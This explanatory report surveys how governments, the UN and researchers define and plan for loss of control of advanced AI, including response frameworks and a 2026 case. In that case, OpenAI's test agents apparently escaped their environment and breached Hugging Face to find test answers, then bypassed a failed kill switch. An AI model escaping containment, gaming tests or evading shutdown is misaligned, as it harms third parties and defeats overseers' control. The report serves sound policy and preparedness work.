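# How governments and international institutions have discussed and planned for loss of control of advanced AI

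## What loss of control means and what planning for it involves

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised this concern in the early decades of computing. Governments took it up in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. The summit's declaration listed problems of control among the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents that developers build on them. An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running code or searching the web. Ministers, diplomats and company heads have often spoken about the risk since then. Planning for it is harder than discussing it, because a plan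 has to specify who does what in an emergency, and someone must first decide what would count as one.

### The definition and its two branches

The wording on loss of control with the broadest international backing comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. The report describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies, such as China and the European Union.

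The two branches call for different planning. Where control is extremely costly to regain, an emergency plan can still help. People can find the system, contain it by cutting its access to computers, accounts and networks, and repair the damage, perhaps after switching off services on which others depend. Where control is impossible to regain, a response plan cannot help, and any protection must already be in place. An official who takes "loss of control" to mean only the second branch may dismiss planning as pointless when it could help in the first.

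Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss of control, where a system's own behaviour undermines the people overseeing it. They mostly set aside the passive kind, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions. Emergency plans suit the active kind much better, since a gradual slide into dependence has no obvious point at which to declare an emergency. Active loss of control requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. People mostly decide how much opportunity a deployment provides. An agent with cloud computing accounts and permission to execute code has far more than a customer-service chatbot.

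### Degrees of loss of control

A definition that runs from an expensive recovery to human extinction is too broad to attach duties to. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, divides the range into degrees in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers read 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough to put a cost on. They classified those 12 by severity (how many people suffer harm, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

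| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to stop | A coding agent wiped a company's production database after receiving explicit instructions to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage; containment is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible | In "CyberChain Reaction", a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems; hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people pull the systems offline |
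| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | An AI system causes the extinction of humanity |

Stix and colleagues do not count a Deviation as loss of control. They draw the line at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, which is a 2011 US government threshold for a cyberattack of national importance, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict. None fell below the line, which is a large part of their case for the threshold.

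The scale is useful, but the researchers used the same cost estimate for severity and for persistence, so the two always rise together on their graph. This is a weakness for planners because the scheme has no obvious place for an agent that has copied itself onto untraceable computers and would be very hard to stop, but has done no harm yet. Strict loss of control is also narrower than the "impossible" branch of the international definition, because people might lose control for good and survive.

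Stix and colleagues also criticised the previous edition of the international review. Its definition required "no clear path to regaining control", which left unclear whether a case counted as loss of control if recovery was hard but feasible. Under the 2026 wording, such a case counts if recovery would be extremely costly. The EU's code of practice for AI developers sets a lower bar, the loss of the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers the wiped database, although Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters intended this.

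### Misuse, accident and cyberattack

In misuse, a person directs an AI system to do harm, and the remedy begins with finding that person. In an accident, a system fails and causes damage, but its operator can still stop it. The term "cyberattack" describes what happens to the victim's computers, whether the attacker is a criminal gang, an AI system following the gang's instructions, or an AI system acting without anyone's instructions. A cyberattack can therefore also be a loss of control, and the victim may be unable to tell whether it is.

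Something close to this happened in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gave the first public account in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. It had found an intruder in its production systems. Its staff could tell that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, in many thousands of separate actions, but not which model the agents used. They supposed that an attacker had either defeated the safeguards of a commercial model or used an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and they reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

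The next day OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, announced that the agents were its own. It had reduced the usual safeguards on several models and was testing how well they could hack in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. Without any human directing them to, the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

OpenAI had been slow to understand this itself. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training first reached the internet without permission in late May, and one internal team noticed. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed some gaps and rebuilt the service, and tests resumed. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet. The people leading the response did not understand the significance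 of what the other team had seen. A monitoring alert on 19 July finally prompted an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face a day later.

For an official who took a call about the break-in on 16 July, a criminal investigation was the sensible response to the evidence then available. But no criminal was directing the agents. The most effective measure was to stop the test runs, which only one company could do, and it did not yet know it was the source. A plan that begins only once somebody has established a loss of control would have begun at least four days late.

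### What had happened by December 2026

In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents. Kahn wrote that some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that in others agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

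OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July and announced tighter security on 18 August. On 20 September an agent escaped containment again. It was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet, and it found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that it ran for two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the kill switch failed. OpenAI then paused training a second time. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that in October the company stopped giving frontier models internet access during training.

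The July events met only half of the international definition of loss of control. For a time the agents operated outside anyone's control, but OpenAI regained control within days of understanding what was happening, and the known harm fell mostly on the companies involved. In Apollo's terms these were probably Deviations, though the label is a poor fit for hundreds of agents inside another company's servers. The examples Stix and colleagues had in mind were a deleted database and an unauthorised purchase. The July events would easily qualify as loss of control under a literal reading of the EU's wording.

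Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), which counted three major escapes by early September, objects to "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. The objection has some merit. OpenAI traces the July intrusion largely to cheating, which is far from revolt. Of the test tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% came from a set that none of its models had ever solved, and the agents looked elsewhere for answers. But the definition of loss of control does not require revolt, and a system that breaks into other people's servers in pursuit of a test score still needs to be stopped.

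### The dispute over likelihood

People who expect trouble soon base their view mainly on trends. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the threat would plausibly grow considerably within a couple of years, as models became more capable and companies and governments gained reasons to trust them with more. They also argue that once an AI system has enough ability and access to cause a catastrophe, a single malfunction could trigger one. Preventing this forever would require every such system to run its whole life without a relevant fault, a standard no complex technology has met. They conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid the threat indefinitely.

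That may be right in the long run, but the argument doesn't establish when a catastrophe would occur. If the chance of a catastrophe is the same *p* every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. Over a century, that chance is about 63% if *p* is 1% and about 1% if *p* is 0.01%. *p* may also change over time, since safeguards may improve or decay. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate these probabilities, so the case for urgency has to rest on the trends.

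The summer's events strengthened that side. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quoted Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who called the July incident a "warning shot to not make them smarter". OpenAI also called it a warning shot and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported that some experts think such systems are fundamentally unpredictable.

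Bengio and colleagues report that other experts believe AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues themselves judged in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. They wrote that agents lost track of long tasks, and that those that misbehaved in laboratory tests typically failed in basic ways or got caught. Events in July contradicted part of this assessment. Agents kept an intrusion going for days, partly by leaving notes from which other agents could carry on, and for weeks nobody in a position to stop them understood what they were doing. But no published account describes an agent that kept going for long once its operator tried to stop it.

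A more careful form of doubt concerns the evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. For each study, three authors separately judged whether the test measured the right thing, covered all of it and would carry over to real use. Their verdict was "weakly plausible", both overall and for six of the eight properties. This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, so an event rated "weakly plausible" could still be likely. The two available studies on autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions, and the evidence leaned against on situational awareness, which is roughly a model's grasp of what it is and where it is running.

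Bengio and colleagues took close to the opposite view on situational awareness, writing that leading models were starting to show it reliably. The two groups seem to differ largely in what they accept as proof. Uuk and colleagues discount tests that a model might pass by reciting memorised facts about itself, while Bengio and colleagues give weight to cases in which a model writes in its reasoning, partway through a test, that it may be being tested. The second kind of evidence is more worrying for an emergency planner, because if a model behaves differently when tested, every reassuring test result is less reliable.

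None of the 19 studies scored high on how well its results apply to real use. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties ever will, since no responsible researcher would let a model act without restrictions to find out. The July incident accidentally supplied some of the missing evidence, but mainly about cheating and unauthorised cooperation between agents, and much less about whether a model would resist being shut down. The review also covers systems only up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to keep investing in evaluation, without dismissing the risk or diverting money from risks with stronger evidence.

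### Preventing an emergency and preparing for one

A government can plan for loss of control without settling this dispute, just as it can plan for a pandemic without knowing when the next one will occur. It needs to distinguish prevention from preparedness. Prevention lowers the chance of an emergency, and includes training models to behave as intended, testing them before release and limiting what they can reach. Preparedness means having the means in place to detect an emergency, respond to it and recover. OpenAI's October decision to cut off internet access was prevention. A reliable way to halt an agent within minutes would have been preparedness, but the company did not have one on 20 September.

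Hugging Face offers some simple examples. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company afterwards arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead, and they advise others to have one vetted and ready beforehand. These measures would not have kept the agents out, but they affect how long an intrusion lasts and how soon anyone understands it.

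Detection may be the weakest part of planning for loss of control. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argued in December that AI companies had quickly locked down their systems after the summer but had not improved their ability to detect loss of control at the same pace, and that nobody can contain a problem they cannot see. The July chronology supports her, although somebody at OpenAI did see part of the problem in May, and the information did not reach the people who needed it. That was a failure of procedure as much as of technology, and governments can write procedures. Stix and colleagues accordingly want emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect, and RAND, an American research organisation, devoted a 2025 report to this kind of preparedness.

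### Four levels of planning and five questions

Institutions differ widely in how far they have gone beyond acknowledging the risk. Four levels of planning make them comparable:

1. The institution mentions the risk, for instance in a speech, declaration or strategy.
2. It calls for planning, by itself or by others.
3. It has a written procedure or legal duty that covers AI.
4. It has a procedure specific to loss of control, and the people who would use it have rehearsed it.

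The last step is a large one. An ordinary cyberattack plan that also mentioned AI would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but it would have led officials to look for a human hacker.

To tell whether a document is a contingency plan, meaning a procedure agreed in advance for an emergency, a reader can ask five questions. The first is who declares the emergency. In early July the people leading OpenAI's response lacked a fact that their colleagues had known since May, so the answer has to include how information reaches the person who decides. The second is what evidence or threshold triggers the declaration. An agent's unexplained presence on the internet is a better trigger than an outage, but someone has to choose the trigger before the event. The third is what powers the people responding have. An order to halt a test run works only if a company is obliged to obey it, and it may achieve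 nothing against an open-weight model, because the developer cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. The fourth is whom they notify. Hugging Face went to the police when OpenAI was the only organisation able to stop the agents. The fifth is whether anyone has rehearsed the plan, if only in a table-top exercise, where officials talk through their decisions in a simulated crisis. OpenAI had a kill switch in September, but it did not work when the company needed it.

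## What researchers say a response plan should contain

Research on controlling AI mostly concerns prevention. Most of the work on what to do once a system is out of control has appeared since the start of 2025. In July 2026, the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, still listed incident response as a research priority. Two of the fuller proposed plans are RAND's 2025 report and a framework that Ross Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, published in May 2026. Together they cover an emergency from the first warning to the clean-up. The weakest point in both is the early decision that an emergency exists.

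### From warning signs to containment

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) begins with warning signs. Researchers have seen early forms of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models, and more capable models might use such abilities to evade oversight. But governments and developers do not agree on which abilities matter most or how far safeguards offset them, so two officials could draw opposite conclusions from the same test result.

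The next part of a plan is detection, which depends largely on tests before release and on developers' monitoring of their own systems, with little checking by outsiders. Models may behave differently when tested, and people can run and alter open-weight models without anyone monitoring them. Somani and colleagues want governments to agree with developers on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and to track large computing resources. They want developers to make their benchmarks more reliable. Testing can also create the danger it is meant to reveal, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in.

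The report's main finding on escalation is that no clear threshold exists for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' published safety frameworks take different approaches. Somani and colleagues ask developers to write escalation protocols and practise them regularly. They ask governments to set up disclosure channels, protect whistleblowers at AI companies and consider making incident reports mandatory. Asking governments only to consider mandatory reporting may be too weak. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies. It expects voluntary information-sharing with the US government to prove insufficient as the companies come to have more to lose from transparency.

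Firewalls and malware detection are essential for containment but may not be enough, especially if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. Developers should therefore prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments should help protect a model's weights (its learned parameters), because anyone who has them can run the model.

This division of labour is sensible because companies are closest to the systems and can stop them, while governments can compel reporting and call other governments. A response plan still needs a trigger, which later work has tried to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* applies eight criteria to an incident in sequence, on the principle that escalation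 must come early enough for other countries to help contain the problem.

Indicators such as scheming are useful for judging a model over months. They are much less useful during an incident, when staff must decide quickly, because investigators may argue for weeks about whether an agent was scheming. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company is developing triggers based on conduct, such as attempts to get around a security boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents in separate test runs. These are more practical because staff can see them in the logs without first deciding what the model was trying to do.

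*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. That definition fairly describes what a response plan should prevent, but damage is a poor trigger for the plan because officials who waited for harm on that scale would have missed every easy opportunity to act.

### Gruetzemacher's split between response and resilience

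In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) focuses on what follows detection and leaves out detection itself. He adopts the international definition of loss of control and recommends response for cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and resilience, built beforehand, for cases where it is "impossible".

Response has two steps. Containment stops the system from operating freely by targeting what it depends on, chiefly data centres, networks and electricity. "Threat neutralization" then removes the danger before anyone lifts those measures. Without this second step, a system that survived in a dormant state could resume operating once the network came back. Recovery follows, and after a severe incident it has to repair the damage caused by both the AI and the containment.

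Gruetzemacher claims that preparation can make an AI system that would have been impossible to stop merely very costly to stop. For example, a system that could seize every power station might be unstoppable unless each station had a physical shutdown that no software could override. He suggests that restarting a station should require two people to authenticate in person. He would also have autonomous robots stop working unless they regularly received cryptographic permission from infrastructure under human control, with the check built into the hardware. These defences rely on physical and mathematical limits, so their designers do not have to outwit a superintelligent system.

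That would be a great advance if it worked. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to the RAND research behind this idea, points out that defences able to stop a hostile superintelligence would also protect against a criminal or a government that controlled one. But Gruetzemacher's method requires an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, and he admits it is unclear which organisation could manage such a project. A hardware lock also does little against a system that persuades the person holding the key to open it. During an emergency, officials won't know whether recovery is possible, so they would have to respond as if it were.

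Gruetzemacher's other kind of resilience is the ability to feed people and supply hospitals through a long network or power cut. A country's leaders would be readier to order such a cut if they had this ability. Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable, but notes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Resilience is probably less contentious than slowing AI development, but it may still go unfunded.

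### Accidental and adversarial cases

Gruetzemacher further divides the recoverable cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which people lose control for structural reasons, for instance because many agents interact faster than people can follow. For accidental cases, he recommends circuit-breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly. For adversarial cases, he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise each harsher step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He grades both by how much infrastructure people have to restrict.

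| Class | Against an adversarial system | Against an accidental failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant restriction of infrastructure | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches; mandatory human checkpoints |
| 1: significant restriction | Cutting networks; denying access to computing | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; splitting up national networks |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

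A Class 2 response would probably disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where human disempowerment is imminent, and thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable at that level because a false alarm would itself be catastrophic. Circuit-breakers at the lower levels are cheap enough to install now.

The July incident does not fit the distinction well. If the agents were only cheating on a test, as the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward also argues in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), they were not trying to defeat human control, and the case was accidental. But Gruetzemacher justifies circuit-breakers by arguing that accidental dynamics stop when people break the connections that sustain them, and the agents did not stop. After OpenAI rebuilt the service they were exploiting, they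 found another way onto the internet within days. Someone choosing between a quick reset and a lasting shutdown needs to know whether the system works around the first attempt to stop it, and can leave its motive to a later investigation.

The accidental category is also too broad, because it includes gradually growing dependence on AI, which involves no sudden change that would trigger a circuit-breaker. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the categories overlap and that the framework needs considerable work before anyone could use it.

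### The most drastic options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures that might have worldwide reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. It assumes an extreme case, in which an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

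The first measure is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. The pulse might wreck power grids, and other nuclear states could easily mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate. It might also fail to damage the intended targets, since buildings provide shielding and nobody can know its real effect without trying it. Vermeer thinks it may not be a viable option at all.

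Shutting down the internet would disrupt finance, public safety and the control systems of essential industries. It would also be very hard, because the internet has few central points of failure and most of the organisations that would have to cooperate are outside American control. A capable system might find other routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

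The last option is to release other AI programs to use up the computing power that the rogue system needs or to hunt it down. Vermeer considers this more promising and less destructive than the other options, but highly speculative. A program under tight human control might be too constrained to defeat the rogue system, but loosening that control might create a second emergency. However, the program's operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to scavenge for computing power. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, would use such programs mainly after containment, because they do not quickly cut off what a rogue system depends on.

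Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so preventing such a crisis matters most. He also finds that planning with other countries beforehand would create better options, because partners could then act locally and quickly. This second finding is the most useful for governments, since drastic measures look necessary mainly when nobody has prepared more modest ones.

### A hypothetical incident, hour by hour

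Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model over a weekend. The developer's plan combines the proposals above with a rule OpenAI adopted after July. Under that rule, the people on call have 30 minutes after a severe alert to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they should pause the activity.

At 02:00 on Saturday, a monitor flags an agent that has used a password nobody gave it to connect to an outside cloud account. The alert wakes a security engineer and a safety researcher. By 02:30 they have not found an innocent explanation, so they pause the test. They do not need an executive's permission, because a mistaken pause would waste only some computing time.

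By 03:00 they can see that the pause was incomplete, because other processes the agent had started are still running. The plan names an incident leader and a deputy. The deputy answers the phone and has the test cluster physically disconnected from the network. A plan needs this kind of fallback, since OpenAI's kill switch failed in September.

At 05:00 an outgoing transfer large enough to contain the model's weights appears in the logs. Until now the company has handled the incident alone. The plan requires it to seek outside help once it suspects the model has been copied, even without proof, so the deputy calls the cloud provider and a duty officer at the government's AI security institute. The officer brings in the national cyber agency.

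By 08:00 the provider has suspended the account and preserved its disks as evidence. The disks show that the file was then sent to a second provider in another country. Neither the developer nor its government can order that company to act. Officials call their foreign counterparts, but whether they reach anyone on a Saturday depends on arrangements made long before.

By 14:00 the second provider has found the rented machines, but they are empty and there are no further leads. Nobody knows whether a copy survives or is running.

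| Measure | If the weights never left | If a copy is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the test and disconnecting the cluster | Stops the agents | Stops only the agents inside the company |
| Cancelling stolen passwords | Closes off accounts the agents were using | Still useful, though the copy may obtain others |
| Suspending the cloud account | Removes an outside foothold | Works only on accounts that investigators have found |
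| Deleting or locking the developer's weights | Prevents a restart | Does nothing to the copy |

At 02:00 on Sunday, 24 hours in, ministers must decide whether to go further. They could close a cloud region, a Class 1 measure that would interrupt many businesses. Gruetzemacher suggests that each class of containment is justified once the incident has caused roughly as much damage as the containment would. This incident has caused almost no damage so far, so under that rule ministers should wait. But waiting gives a surviving copy time to spread. A better rule would compare the damage from containment with the damage officials expect if they hold back, although ministers would then be acting on a guess about a system nobody can find.

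A large model needs a lot of specialised hardware to run at a useful speed, so cloud companies can search for an escaped model by looking for customers whose heavy use they cannot explain. This would not catch every case. Gruetzemacher imagines a copy spread across household devices that stays dormant until containment ends and then runs extremely slowly.

The hardest decision may be when to declare the emergency over. In July, OpenAI had full access to its own systems and knew which family of models to look for. By 23 July, staff had locked the weights and reported that every workload using those models had been shut down. On 29 July, the company shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. If a company can miss a model on its own systems, officials searching other people's computers in several countries could never be certain that they had finished.

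### Where the borrowed ideas fail

Most of the structure of a response plan comes from cybersecurity planning. Gruetzemacher's steps follow a standard cycle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs from preparation through detection, containment and recovery to a review afterwards. Much of this cycle also works well for AI incidents. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 file repositories that agents had used as a message board, much as they would have done after a human intrusion.

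But cyber responders look for an attacker, and attribution is harder when there may be no human one. Attribution was also a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on rogue agents. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source only when they compared notes and found that they were dealing with the same stolen credentials. Recovery also differs. Restoring a clean backup gets the victim of an ordinary attack working again, but after a loss of control, the developer's saved copy of the model may be what caused the trouble.

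Automatic shutdown is modeled on nuclear power, where reactor operators know which quantities to measure and which readings are dangerous, and the fuel stays in the building when the reaction stops. Stock exchanges can likewise halt trading after a steep fall because everyone can see the price. AI developers have not agreed on a measurement that signals danger, and a model's weights can be copied to computers outside the company. The comparison therefore holds best within a single company, before any copy escapes.

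Gruetzemacher's escalation ladder comes from nuclear strategy, where graduated threats show resolve and leave the opponent a way out. He says his version is mainly about proportion and authority, but he also argues that strong defences would deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. Deterrence would require the system to weigh its chances of success and hold back when they look poor. He offers no evidence that AI systems would do so, and the agents in July kept trying new routes when old ones closed.

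Pandemic planning is a better guide to timing. Like a virus, a self-copying AI system can spread across borders and is easiest to stop while there are few copies. Health officials therefore act on early signs of an outbreak, before they know how bad it will be. Unlike a virus, a capable agent might read the response plan and change its behaviour. But it also depends on electricity and chips, and a government can contact the owners of both.

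*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) draws on US rules for civil aviation, nuclear power and hazardous biological research. AI companies would define in advance which events count as incidents, then promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. Defining incidents in advance is clearly right, but companies can only report incidents they know about. A plane crash is hard to miss, whereas OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, three days before it found evidence that its own agents were involved. Reporting rules would be more useful if they also covered unexplained events, such as an agent being on the internet without permission.

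### Resilience as a competitive advantage

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper from July, argues that this preparation could help governments win the AI race, though those that see AI as a race may regard it as a handicap. The "pentathlon" is five contests: developing human-level AI, adopting AI across the economy, dominating the world market, using AI for military power and avoiding a large-scale disaster. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures combine in unforeseen ways, and some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices. Companies are now adding unpredictable agents to such systems.

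If so, a country's success depends on the benefits it gets from AI minus the damage from AI accidents. The first country to develop an advanced system gains an early lead, but the benefits arrive over many years, so a slower country that suffers less damage could overtake it. Jackson thinks even a modest advantage in resilience might be enough.

An invented example shows when this would be true. Suppose two countries each gain 100 a year from advanced AI, and the leader starts three years earlier. If the leader loses 40 a year to accidents and the follower loses 30, the follower's total catches up 21 years after the leader began. If they lose 90 and 80, it catches up after six years. The follower's advantage is 10 a year in both cases, but it matters far more when accidents wipe out most of the gains. This fits Jackson's view that resilience becomes more important as the risk grows. It also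 means that a government expecting mild accidents has little competitive reason to invest in resilience. The argument fails if the leader can use its three-year lead to shut rivals out permanently.

Jackson is mostly concerned with frequent accidents that fall well short of national catastrophe. He draws on civil defence and the American effort against terrorism after September 2001, in which households, companies and local authorities all had a part. His argument does not by itself justify a plan for losing control of a powerful system, but the preparations overlap. A hospital that can work for several days without its cloud software will cope better with an ordinary AI failure, and will also make a minister less afraid to order the cloud region shut down.

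## The United Nations

In the hypothetical incident above, the response slowed once a copy of the model might have reached a second country, because officials could not order a foreign company to act. The United Nations (UN), which has 193 member states, is an obvious place for governments to agree in advance how they would help one another in such a case. Diplomats there have discussed AI with growing alarm since 2023, and by late 2026 more than 30 governments wanted to explore a new international institution for it. But the diplomats have not yet written a procedure that an official could follow in an emergency.

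### The Security Council from 2023 to 2025

The Security Council has 15 members and deals with threats to international peace. Its decisions can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, which both have a veto, so the Council cannot impose anything on those developers unless both governments allow it.

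Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported that, at the first meeting, China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Only China's remark concerned loss of control, since the American warning was about governments' deliberate use of AI. Neither remark addressed what to do if control were lost.

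Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired the second meeting, a broad discussion of what AI means for peace and security (summarised in Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*). Council members had also held an informal session on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023. Much of the early attention therefore went to harm people do with AI.

Loss of control came up explicitly in a high-level Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, chaired by South Korea's president. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, listed the loss of human control among the risks most relevant to the Council, alongside malicious use and the concentration of power. He wanted much more research on trustworthy AI and substantial government oversight, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. Both would help prevent an emergency rather than respond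 to one. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* records that UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke in the same debate of existential threats from the misuse of AI, particularly by the military, and asked for a treaty banning autonomous weapons by 2026.

That week, more than 200 public figures and AI researchers, including 10 Nobel laureates, also asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI development by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* warned that turning the call into action would be difficult. With less than a month left before the deadline, governments have not agreed on any red lines.

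### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, set up two bodies for AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting where governments discuss the subject with companies, academics and civil society. UN News (2025) reported that Guterres hoped the two bodies would connect science with policy and include every country in the discussions.

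Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a company, make it report an incident, order it to stop a model or oblige a state to do anything. The Panel's role under the resolution is to inform policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, which would create no duties even if every participant agreed.

The Panel published a preliminary report at the start of July 2026. Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) quotes its main warning, which lists harm to users' mental health, AI's "potential use as a destructive tool", effects on society, the economy and the environment, and "challenges associated with controlling the technology". That last phrase could cover anything from a chatbot that doesn't follow instructions to human extinction. It is much less useful to an official than the definition of loss of control in the *International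 AI Safety Report*, which at least specifies how hard it must be to regain control.

Bengio, who also co-chairs the Panel, was blunter in an interview published on the eve of the first Dialogue. He pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, thought the UN was the right body to act but wondered whether its member states would do so. Both remarks appear in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

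The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador. Its clearest achievement was attendance. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The Dialogue did not produce an agreed way to manage the risks, and in November he was still asking states to begin discussing one. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the discussion of safe and secure AI, was more optimistic. The summary of Finlay (2026), *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, states that the roadmap "is already in our hands", though governments had not yet adopted one.

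The events that led to the Hugging Face break-in were already under way while the delegates were in Geneva. OpenAI did not yet understand them, so it could hardly have warned anyone. But neither of the new UN bodies is responsible for receiving such a warning or passing it to the governments that might need it.

### The company heads at the Security Council

Guterres warned reporters of a "race to the bottom on AI safety" a week before world leaders gathered in New York in September. He wanted the countries at the frontier of AI to exchange information and agree on some common limits. When a reporter asked whether the gathering was the perfect occasion for an AI summit, he replied that there was no time to prepare one properly.

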